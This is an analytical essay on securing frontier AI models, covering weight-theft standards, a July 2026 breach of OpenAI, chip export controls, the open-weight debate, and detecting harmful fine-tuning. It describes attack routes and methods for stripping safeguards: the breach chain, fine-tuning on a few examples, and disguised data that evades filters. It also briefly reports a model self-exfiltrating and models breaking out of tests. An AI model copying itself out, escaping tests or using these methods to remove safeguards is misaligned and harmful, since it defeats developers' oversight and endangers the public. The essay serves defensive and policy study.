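The March 2026 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues is the most detailed public attempt to turn RAND's fifth level into requirements. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded a year earlier that works with security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The draft adapts more than 40 controls from a catalogue that the US standards agency NIST maintains for high-security organisations.

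The proposed network is designed to withstand an attacker comparable to 1,000 people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. It has no connection to the outside world. Its "weight enclaves" hold the most sensitive models and run only software that has passed tests and been cryptographically signed. Each enclave occupies a single building and has a hardware limit on outgoing data.

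The rooms have no windows unless safety codes require them. Staff enter through pairs of interlocking doors, two authorised people must be present at all times, and shielding keeps electromagnetic signals from escaping. Any transfer that exceeds an enclave's data limit must be made on encrypted disks.

The task force wants developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. It starts with buildings and hardware because they can't be changed quickly. Builders have to install the shielding and continuous walls during construction. Chip designers have to include features such as memory isolation and protected keys before sending a design for manufacture, and those features take years to develop. A company that waits until it has a dangerous model will have to use whatever chips and buildings already exist.

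Thiergart and colleagues avoid RAND's difficulty with internet-connected models by focusing on a laboratory close to automating AI research, where a model is worth more for its work inside the company than for what customers pay to use it. Such a laboratory could keep its best model on an isolated network and sell access to a weaker one. A company that depends on selling its newest model would find this much harder.

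The draft by Thiergart and colleagues leaves open whether private vetting can be good enough without government help, and whether even two encryption devices in series can secure a long-distance link against a leading state. If they can't, developers may be unable to train one model across distant sites. All outside data has to be screened for hidden attacks on the models that will read it, but the best available screening can't reliably catch a sophisticated attacker. The draft also treats a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but leaves specific measures against this to a later version.

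### Where developers stand

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states (Faisal, 2026). The article cites two people familiar with the matter who put both companies at or just below RAND's security level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said neither fully met that level.

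Anthropic disputed this description of the reviews, saying RAND had conducted them without access to its internal systems. Neither company immediately answered Reuters, which could not independently confirm the report. An outside review can easily miss defences a company has good reason to keep secret, so the exact rating deserves some caution.

The broader finding doesn't depend on the anonymous sources. In a risk report in August, Anthropic had already said that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers using chains of previously unknown flaws. It said that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and that no frontier developer met the necessary standard. Anthropic and its critics dispute how close it comes to level 3, but they agree that it can't reliably stop a capable state.

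This gap was partly a matter of policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic security standard that covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees. It covered state programmes only if they used broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard, covering theft by states, once AI progress accelerated dramatically.

AI companies are trying to improve their security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they are recruiting former intelligence staff, which fits RAND's advice that a level 4 security team needs experience of dealing with intelligence agencies. OpenAI said in November that it trains its models in an environment without an internet connection, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). This removes one route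 for stealing the weights during training, but customers still need access to the finished model.

Meanwhile, the companies have more worth stealing. Faisal reports that two days before the *Financial Times* story, the US National Security Agency warned that AI companies' undisclosed discoveries posed a significant threat to cryptographic systems. A state that reads other countries' encrypted messages would have an obvious reason to make those companies its top targets.

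### The Hacktron breach

An attack in July 2026 gives some idea of how an attacker much weaker than a state can get in. Three researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026), gained access to OpenAI's internal code and reported it to the company. *Hacking OpenAI* (Rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) explains how they did it.

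The researchers started with OpenAI's public help forum, which ran on software from another company, Discourse. The forum passed uploaded photos in certain formats to libheif, a widely used image-processing library. The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to look for flaws in the installed copy, and it found that some security fixes were missing. The library's developers had changed the vulnerable code the year before without labelling the change as a security fix. A malicious image let the researchers run their own programs on the forum's server.

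They then exploited a mistake in OpenAI's login system to take over the ChatGPT accounts of people who signed in to the forum, including employees. These accounts gave access to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which employees had connected to the company's code. To demonstrate this access without reading anything sensitive, the researchers used an employee's Codex to propose a harmless change to OpenAI's main code repository. The whole operation took less than 72 hours.

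OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first report and later paid the researchers $6,500. It said the payment was for the flaw in its own login system, because its rules had excluded tests on the forum.

The researchers demonstrated access only to code, so the breach doesn't prove that a thief could have taken model weights. Code can still reveal research methods and help an attacker plan the next step. The researchers' path also supports RAND's emphasis on closing every kind of gap. It ran through a help forum, an easily overlooked part of the company's security, which shared a login system with accounts that could reach its most valuable software.

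Claude's part in the attack is a problem for RAND's security levels, which sort attackers by their resources. In 2024, skill was one of the scarcer resources. If a model can search an unfamiliar software library for flaws, small groups can attempt attacks that used to take a larger team. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but they have to fix all the important ones, while an attacker needs only a few that can be combined.

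### Is partial protection worth the cost?

Some of RAND's experts believed that no system could ever seriously obstruct the strongest state operations. RAND's list of well-defended victims gives this view some support, since it includes several American intelligence agencies and the Iranian nuclear programme. Other experts argued that level 3 would be enough against every attacker. There is too little public evidence about the best operations for either group to prove its case.

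A defence can be worth having even if it fails against the most determined attacker. A state that uses a secret security flaw risks exposing it, and may prefer to save it for another target. Stronger defences force the attacker to use more such flaws, stay hidden for longer and involve more people, any of whom might make a mistake. RAND cautions that this deterrent is weaker than it looks, because a state that has already built its tools and networks can use them again with little extra effort.

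Delaying theft also helps, since it gives defenders time to prepare. A stolen model becomes outdated, so the thief has to steal again to keep up, which gives the developer another chance to notice. But a single theft could do lasting damage if the model were good enough to speed up the thief's own AI research.

The main drawback of protecting weights from a state is slower research. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) reports Rosen's view that the companies would have to isolate their systems, tighten control of suppliers and restrict what employees can reach, all of which could slow development. Under the SL5 draft, researchers could not write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave. Thiergart and colleagues try to reduce the delay by letting AI-written experiments run outside the enclaves, in confined environments that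 don't need full human review. Nobody has published a measurement of how much time a laboratory would lose overall.

Commercial pressure makes companies reluctant to accept even small delays. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned OpenAI's executives about weak security months before its models broke out of tests and attacked other organisations. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time.

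A company that slows down for security bears the whole burden, while part of the benefit goes to everyone else a stolen model might have harmed. That is a good reason for requiring the same of every company. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the laboratories should have to do much more. A national rule would keep a careful company from losing ground to its domestic rivals, though not to foreign ones. Rosen wants the government to contribute classified threat assessments and specialist expertise that companies can't get elsewhere.

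The case for finishing level 3 is strong whatever one believes about states, because it also protects against criminals and employees. Level 5 is harder to justify for a model that will soon have an open-weight equivalent, and easier to justify for one that can do a laboratory's research or break widely used encryption. A developer can prepare for level 5 without slowing its researchers, by ordering suitable chips and putting up shielded buildings before it has a model that needs the stricter working rules.

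## Should the spread of powerful models be restricted, and would restriction work?

Protecting weights from thieves does not stop a developer from publishing its own weights, or a rival from buying enough chips to train an equivalent model. To limit that kind of spread, governments and companies can use export controls on chips, vetted access to dangerous capabilities, conditions on open release, and agreements among states not to share.

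### How the restrictions are supposed to work

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods abroad. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began controlling exports of AI chips on 7 October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced chips and the equipment for making them (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The law firm Morrison Foerster says the aim is to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for developing and running frontier models (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

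American policy has since gone back and forth. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have introduced licensing for chips worldwide and for the weights of some closed models. That May, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A January 2026 rule let officials approve such sales case by case. Its Federal Register notice lists conditions, including enough supply for American buyers and independent testing of the chips in the United States.

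These rules dealt mainly with where chips went, but Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries and use them over the internet. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an American agency began mapping these legal rentals after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to them. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for chips they know will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

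The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a yardstick, counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials fear that buyers will pass them on. It removes the unenforced control on model weights, which leaves American export policy focused on chips.

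Vetted access leaves the weights with the provider, which decides who may use a model for sensitive work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, give the example of virologists studying pathogens. The provider verifies who they are and why they need help, then lifts some of the model's restrictions for them, and can withdraw access if they misuse it. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, also recommend staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually. Both approaches depend on how well the provider checks its customers. The resellers that ran 20,000 fraudulent Claude accounts at once would presumably try to get past these checks too.

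A government could also set conditions that developers must meet before they publish weights. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes tiers, with stricter requirements for more capable models. OpenAI's testing of its open-weight model gpt-oss shows what such a requirement might involve. As Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recount in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, OpenAI delayed the release in July 2025 and fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks. It then published the weights because it judged the model not "substantially" more dangerous than others already available. It makes sense to test a model after modifying it as an attacker would. But if developers compare each model only with existing ones, the accepted level of danger can gradually rise, since each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable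 models within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

States can agree not to let certain models spread. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist, and cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent. Such a ban would need a capability test that rival governments trust. It would also need China's participation, since Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models.

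### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is a bargain between five states that already had nuclear weapons and the rest of its members. The five promised not to help others get these weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The others promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they kept the right to use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. With the original five, these four bring the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy in 1963 feared might exist by the 1970s.

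The treaty relies on fissile material being scarce. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large, expensive plants. Inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as about enough for one bomb, so they know how much missing material matters. Most power reactors run on uranium too weakly enriched for a weapon, which helps inspectors tell peaceful uses from military ones.

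Chips are the usual candidate for this role in AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, recording who owns each chip and inspecting data centres to check that it is still there. They point out that few companies can make the chips and that the computing power used for a model correlates very strongly with its scores on standard tests. Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so inspecting these five companies could cover most of it.

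The comparison no longer holds once a model exists, because its weights cost almost nothing to copy. Chip controls can limit who trains a powerful model and how many copies run at once, but they do little to stop someone who has the modest number of chips needed from running published weights.

Physics fixes the amount of plutonium a bomb needs, whereas AI developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance continues to halve every eight months, a model that is out of a group's reach today will need less than a twentieth as much in three years. A government would have to keep tightening its limits just to maintain the same barrier, and would affect more ordinary users each time. The same chips can train a customer service bot and a hacking model, so AI has no equivalent of low-enriched uranium, which can fuel a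 reactor but can't be used in a bomb. Computing power, unlike uranium, can also be rented over the internet.

Current chip controls also lack the political bargain of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that can't buy American chips haven't agreed to go without them, and get nothing in exchange. The controls are closer to those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their own restrictions on nuclear exports. Promising countries vetted access to leading models in return for inspections and a ban on dangerous releases would be closer to the treaty's bargain, but the excluded countries would have to trust a foreign provider not to cut them off.

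Exceptions also matter more for AI models than for nuclear weapons. In *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, Harris (2023) appeals to nuclear non-proliferation to argue that a dangerous technology should be kept in as few hands as possible even if it can't be eliminated. This argument is sound for objects that stay with their owners. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived four exceptions partly because a North Korean bomb doesn't give anyone else a bomb, whereas a single company that publishes a model gives it to everybody.

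### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't expect to keep powerful AI from a rival superpower. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt formerly ran Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that protecting model weights from the most capable states could take years and would drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. So they aim their non-proliferation measures at terrorists and small hostile states, and rely on a threat to restrain the great powers.

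Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one country came close to an AI that could give it lasting dominance, or that might escape its control, its rivals would sabotage the project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each side refrains from nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return. The saboteurs might begin by secretly degrading a training run, then openly attack a data centre's power or cooling, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. A government that expected this would have little reason to try for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists, because large data centres are extremely hard to protect from missiles and insiders.

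MAIM only loosely resembles nuclear deterrence, however. Under mutual assured destruction, a government threatens to respond to a nuclear attack, which would be obvious. Under MAIM, it has to act beforehand, based on its spies' estimate of how advanced a rival's model is. If the estimate is too low, the sabotage comes too late, and if it is too high, the government attacks a project that threatened nobody and the victim may retaliate.

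Sabotage may also delay a developer only briefly. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iran's centrifuges, but Iran went on enriching uranium. A developer with backup copies of its model could resume training once it had repaired its machines. Bombing the data centre would cause a longer delay but would risk war.

Hendrycks and colleagues offer partial answers to these problems. Governments could say in advance what they would do at each stage, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. The threat of sabotage would give them a reason to accept the inspections. That is plausible, but it makes MAIM depend on the same kind of verification as a treaty, and Hendrycks and colleagues reject treaties without verification as toothless.

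It is also unclear whether both sides are in the race the strategy assumes. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). If he is right, the United States has less reason to sabotage Chinese projects, though Beijing could still feel threatened by an American one.

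### The argument over open release

Supporters of open release see the spread of powerful models as mostly good. In a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open release would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also thought it would be safer, because large institutions with more computing power could use AI to check smaller bad actors. He added that keeping models closed would not keep them from China, since its spies could steal them. This last argument has some force because security at American laboratories is weak.

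Outside scrutiny is another long-standing argument for openness. Anyone can study an open-weight model and look for flaws its developer missed or chose not to disclose. Seger and colleagues accept that this has worked well for ordinary software, but doubt that it carries over to powerful models. Researchers need more time and money to find flaws in a model than in ordinary software, often don't know how to fix them, and can't make users switch to the repaired version. Seger and colleagues suggest giving researchers and auditors special access to closed models. But the developer would then have a say in who examines its product and how, which many advocates of openness want to avoid.

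Both sides also claim that their approach helps defenders. Supporters of open release can point to Hugging Face, which used an open-weight model to investigate an attack on its systems. Seger and colleagues think that more capable models will tend to favour attackers, who can study the weights for weaknesses as well as retrain them. Which side is right probably depends on the field. A software company can use a model to find a flaw and then fix it for millions of users. The human immune system can't be updated that quickly, so a model that helps both virologists and terrorists is much harder to defend against.

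Open weights also let small companies build on a model they could never afford to train. Both companies and governments value not depending on a provider. The Centre for Future Generations notes that France's leading developer, Mistral, presents open models as a way for the country to gain sovereignty in AI. But the Centre found little direct evidence of open models' economic value and relied on studies of related subjects, such as a projection that open-source software would add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. Openness also distributes control only partly, because a company that downloads a model may still have to rent chips from one of the five firms that own most of them.

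The main argument against open release is that nobody can undo it. Harris describes GPT-4chan, which its creator made by training an open-weight model to produce hate speech. Hugging Face took it down after more than 1,500 downloads, but people could still get it elsewhere. One of Harris's students took 15 minutes to install a safeguard-free version of Meta's Llama 2 on a laptop, and it gave "compelling, if not fully coherent" answers about making bombs. The harm to weigh is the extra harm a model makes possible, and a supporter of openness could fairly reply that half-coherent instructions add little to what is already on the internet.

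The Centre for Future Generations acknowledges that no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had occurred at the time of writing, but warns against treating this as evidence of safety. It is some evidence about the models released by then, but much weaker evidence about more capable ones. The first clear proof that a model was too dangerous to release might come from a disaster.

Licensing every large model would be hard to justify on these arguments. In 2023 Harris suggested classing a model as higher-risk if, among other possible tests, its training cost more than $100,000 or it had more than 10 billion weights. Either threshold would now cover many ordinary models. The case for withholding a model is stronger when it would substantially help someone cause a particular catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, and no open equivalent exists. If one does exist, withholding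 another deprives honest users of a tool and barely hinders malicious users.

### What export controls have done to China's computing power

The controls appear to have kept China short of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that at the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, and that this share had fallen over time. The figure excludes smuggled chips.

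Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations support nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. At the middle estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power and raised its share of the world's total from about 5% to about 8%. Customs records offer some corroboration, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

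Chinese companies also gain computing power by renting chips remotely. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. He reports that Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. American officials also suspect Megaspeed of smuggling.

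In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, two analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk tried to count all the computing power available to China, including foreign cloud services. One added up chip supplies and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, while the other estimated how much computing Chinese AI needs and got 2.8 million. They had not shared their numbers beforehand, though the second analyst admits that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out. Epoch AI's figures imply a world total of about 22 million at the end of 2025, so China had perhaps an eighth, even with smuggling and renting. Chinese companies went to great lengths to get chips indirectly, so they would surely have bought more if they could.

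China's own chips have not closed the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is more than the middle estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025, but less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents expected from Nvidia this year. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents (Epoch AI, *Huawei Horinger*, 2026), which is about as much computing power as Nvidia produces in a day and a third.

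Huawei's output also depends partly on foreign parts, as about 510,000 of its 1.5 million chips will use smuggled high-bandwidth memory or stocks from abroad. This memory feeds data to the processor and is the main bottleneck. With only Chinese-made supplies, Huawei's output of computing power could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China can supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

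Washington could weaken the restrictions more by allowing chip sales to China than smugglers have. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so three million would be more than four times the middle estimate for smuggling.

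Chinese open-weight models trail the best American ones by only months, despite US export controls on chips. Scarce chips limit how many experiments a company can run, how large a model it can train and how many customers it can serve, but distillation, rented chips and more efficient methods have helped Chinese companies do a lot with limited supply. The controls also encourage them to do without American suppliers. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to power training. If that continues, the United States will eventually lose much of its control over the supply. For now, the controls are a fairly effective way to limit how much AI China can train and run. But they are a poor way to keep powerful models from spreading, because Chinese developers need to train and publish only one good model to make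 it available to everyone.

### Whether a few months' delay is useful

A delay helps only if defenders use the better model in the meantime and finish their work before attackers catch up. Software is the most promising case. A company with early access to a hosted model can find a flaw and publish a fix before any open-weight model can find it. But users also have to install the fix, and the attacks that GLM-5.3 built from Firefox's security fixes depended on users not having installed them yet. A browser can update itself within days, while a hospital or power company may keep vulnerable equipment for years.

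Half a year is less useful against biological threats. Özcan and colleagues want suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders more rigorously, which would make it harder to act on a model's advice, but governments need time to pass such rules and companies to adopt them. Seger and colleagues accept that a model too dangerous to publish now may be safe to publish later, as these protections improve. Their argument supports holding back some models for years, but no developer can ensure that alone if a competitor will publish an equivalent in six months.

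If open-weight models stay six months behind restricted ones, defenders get another six-month head start with each new advance. How much this helps depends largely on which defenders get early access. A large software company will probably qualify, but the volunteers who maintain a small program, or a hospital in a country the provider doesn't serve, may get the better model only when attackers do.

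## Can harmful fine-tuning be detected or prevented?

A developer can test a model thoroughly before release and still not know what it will do after someone else fine-tunes it. A short training run can remove the model's safeguards or add a dangerous skill, at a tiny fraction of the cost of building the model. Removing safeguards is easier than adding a skill, because the model already has the knowledge and the training only has to change whether it answers.

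Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. As few as ten examples could make a model answer many kinds of harmful questions. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened the safeguards, though less. A company that trains a model on its own customer service records may therefore weaken the model's refusals without meaning to.

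Later models have not resisted tampering much better. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested nine kinds of tampering, eight of them forms of fine-tuning, on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. They tried 40 settings for each attack on each model, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test. Otherwise, a model could look dangerous because it agreed to everything, even if its answers had become useless. They rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. For every model, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74. In a smaller trial, a Llama model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93, so greater size doesn't seem to help.

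Adding a skill the model lacks takes more work, because the attacker needs suitable data, some expertise in the field and much more computing power. When OpenAI's researchers simulated such an attacker in 2025, they assumed a budget of at least $1 million for computing alone. That rules out most criminals, but not a state or a well-funded group.

### What the provider of a hosted model can check

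A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model uploads a set of examples, and the provider does the training. The provider therefore has the training data, the original model and the altered one, and can examine all three before letting the customer use the altered model.

The easiest check is to screen the data with an automatic filter that flags examples containing harmful text. This stops careless attackers, but others can disguise harmful data so that each example looks innocent. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran eight disguised data sets through OpenAI's moderation filter, which flagged nothing in most of them. In one set, it flagged some ordinary examples and missed every harmful one. More capable models are better at screening, but only against some disguises. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026),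 GPT-5.5 always caught three older kinds of disguised data but never caught two other kinds.

The provider can also give the model the same harmful requests before and after training and compare how often it refuses. This doesn't require understanding the data, and it can also catch accidental damage. But a model may pass every standard test and misbehave only in circumstances that the attacker knows about. Several of the models Egler and colleagues deliberately corrupted looked fairly safe until the testers questioned them the way the attacker would.

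A third check compares the two models' activations, the intermediate numbers a network produces as it processes text, which a provider can record. A small classifier called a probe can learn to recognise activation patterns associated with harmful behaviour. Egler and colleagues mention an earlier detector that used probes against one type of disguised training. They expect access to the models' internals to improve their own method, but did not test this.

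An outside auditor may have neither the customer's data nor the model's weights. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) proposes a way to audit without either, aimed at models trained to give biased answers on one task. The auditor compares the probabilities that the original and altered models give to possible next tokens across a long list of tasks. The first stage, which identifies the suspicious task, needs only the five most likely tokens at each position. The method could suit a customer who won't show its records to an outsider, but it works only if the corrupted task is on the auditor's list.

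### An AI auditor for the whole job

Egler and colleagues had an AI agent combine several of these checks. They used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with no special training for the work. The agent could read individual training examples, ask for a summary of the whole data set, question both models, run a test of 330 harmful requests and write short programs. It could use these tools in any order and adapt the test to whatever it suspected after reading the data. It finished by giving the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

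The researchers tested the auditor on eight harmful fine-tuning jobs, all based on attacks from earlier research, and five harmless ones. The harmless jobs were deliberately difficult. One taught the model Kashmiri, for which there is little training data, and another used insecure code written for teaching. The auditor examined each job 20 times with each set of tools, and the study covered more than 1,400 audits in all.

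The provider has to choose the score at which it treats a job as harmful. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent customers. The table shows how often the auditor caught harmful jobs at two false-alarm rates.

| What the auditor could use | Caught with no false alarms | Caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test of harmful requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% |
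| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| The same, plus a test adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |
| Training data and questions, with ten audits reviewed by an eleventh auditor | 49.4% | 50.7% |

With all its tools, the auditor caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. Reading the data helped most, because the auditor could then form a suspicion and test it on the model. But extra tools also led it to find more faults in harmless jobs, which explains why the full set performs so badly when the provider tolerates no false alarms. Having another auditor review ten separate audits largely solved that problem.

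Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. The model trained on Kashmiri sometimes answered harmful requests, though not very coherently. A provider might want to know about such damage even if the customer is innocent, but would presumably repair the model rather than ban the customer.

The 1% false-alarm rate is the least reliable number in the study, because it rests on a single false alarm in 100 audits (five harmless jobs, each audited 20 times). Even if those audits had been independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. They weren't independent, because they repeated the same five jobs, and a real provider's customers would submit far more varied ones. The detection rate is also uncertain, because attackers who know about the auditor will look for data that it can't understand or that misleads it. The researchers' own attempts to distract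 it failed, but they expected that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

Egler and colleagues did not consider their auditor ready for commercial use, but it is cheap. An audit that used only the training data and questions to both models took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job cost $120. Ten such audits and a review would cost at least $10, about 8% of the price of the average job. Newer models would probably make better auditors than Claude Sonnet 4, which dates from 2025, but attackers would have access to them too.

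### Why most alarms would be false

A detector's usefulness also depends on how common harmful jobs are. Suppose 10 of a provider's 10,000 fine-tuning jobs are harmful, and its detector catches 60% of harmful jobs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will flag 6 harmful jobs and about 100 harmless ones, so only about one in 18 flagged jobs will be harmful.

If *p* is the share of jobs that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the probability that a flagged job is harmful is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Here that is 0.0006 / (0.0006 + 0.00999), or about 5.7%. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

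| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful jobs in 10,000 | Jobs flagged | Share of flagged jobs that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 10 | 106 | 6% |
| 100% | 1% | 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 10 | 16 | 38% |
| 60% | 1% | 100 | 159 | 38% |

Catching every harmful job barely raises the share of flagged jobs that are harmful, because false alarms still far outnumber real ones. Cutting false alarms to a tenth raises that share a great deal. Nobody has published how many fine-tuning jobs are harmful, so a provider can't know in advance which row of the table applies to it.

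Automatic punishment would be a bad idea with these numbers, because banning every flagged customer would ban about 17 innocent ones for each guilty one. But the number of alarms is manageable if each one only leads to a closer look. At half a day per job, one member of staff could review all 106 flagged jobs, about 1% of the 10,000, in 53 days. Meanwhile, the provider could delay those jobs or let customers use the models under closer monitoring.

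The second check should be of a different kind from the first, because the auditor tends to make the same mistake about the same job, as with the model trained on Kashmiri. Repeating the same audit would clear 99 of the 100 wrongly flagged jobs if errors were random, but in practice it clears fewer.

The four harmful jobs that get through are a more serious problem, because an attacker can try again. If each job has a 60% chance of being detected, an attacker who submits three independent jobs from three accounts has a 78% chance of getting at least one through. Three accounts would not be hard to get, since resellers of access to Claude have run thousands of fraudulent accounts at once. A provider therefore needs to recognise when a new customer is one it has already rejected.

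A provider that misses a harmful fine-tuning job can still monitor how the customer uses the altered model and withdraw access, although an attacker who disguised the training data may be able to disguise the requests too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open-weight models is misdirected because fine-tuning can also strip the safeguards from hosted models. Both kinds of model do have this vulnerability, but the argument's main weakness is that only the provider of a hosted model gets several chances to notice harmful fine-tuning. Foreign inspectors looking for secret fine-tuning would have fewer chances than the provider.

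### Training a model to resist tampering

No one checks the fine-tuning of an open-weight model, so any defence must be built into the weights before release. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) defines what such a defence must do, using two measures of the model's error in predicting text. The harmful loss is its average error in predicting answers that comply with harmful requests, and the capability loss is its average error on tests of general ability. An attacker wants both to be low, so that the model complies and is still competent. The defender succeeds by keeping the harmful loss high, or by making the capability loss rise whenever the harmful loss falls, so that breaking the safeguards also damages the model's general ability.

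The attacker chooses the data, the training method and the number of training steps (updates to the weights). A defence therefore has to withstand the best combination the attacker can find, not just the one its designers anticipated.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to achieve this by training the model against simulated attacks. The developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning, measures how much it weakens the safeguards, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage. The developer repeats this many times while also training the model to keep its ordinary abilities. Tamirisa and colleagues called their method the first to withstand the rigorous attacks they considered, and concluded that progress on the problem was tractable.

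Independent testing has been much less encouraging. Hossain and colleagues tested the Llama model that Tamirisa's team had published and found that the defence lowered the worst harmfulness score by only 0.12. The defended model also did much worse on the general test, scoring about 0.18 before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version. About 8 percentage points of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues applied the method themselves to three models, it reduced the average harmfulness score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and had no effect on the other two. None of the six other defences they tested stopped a full-strength attack without spoiling the model.

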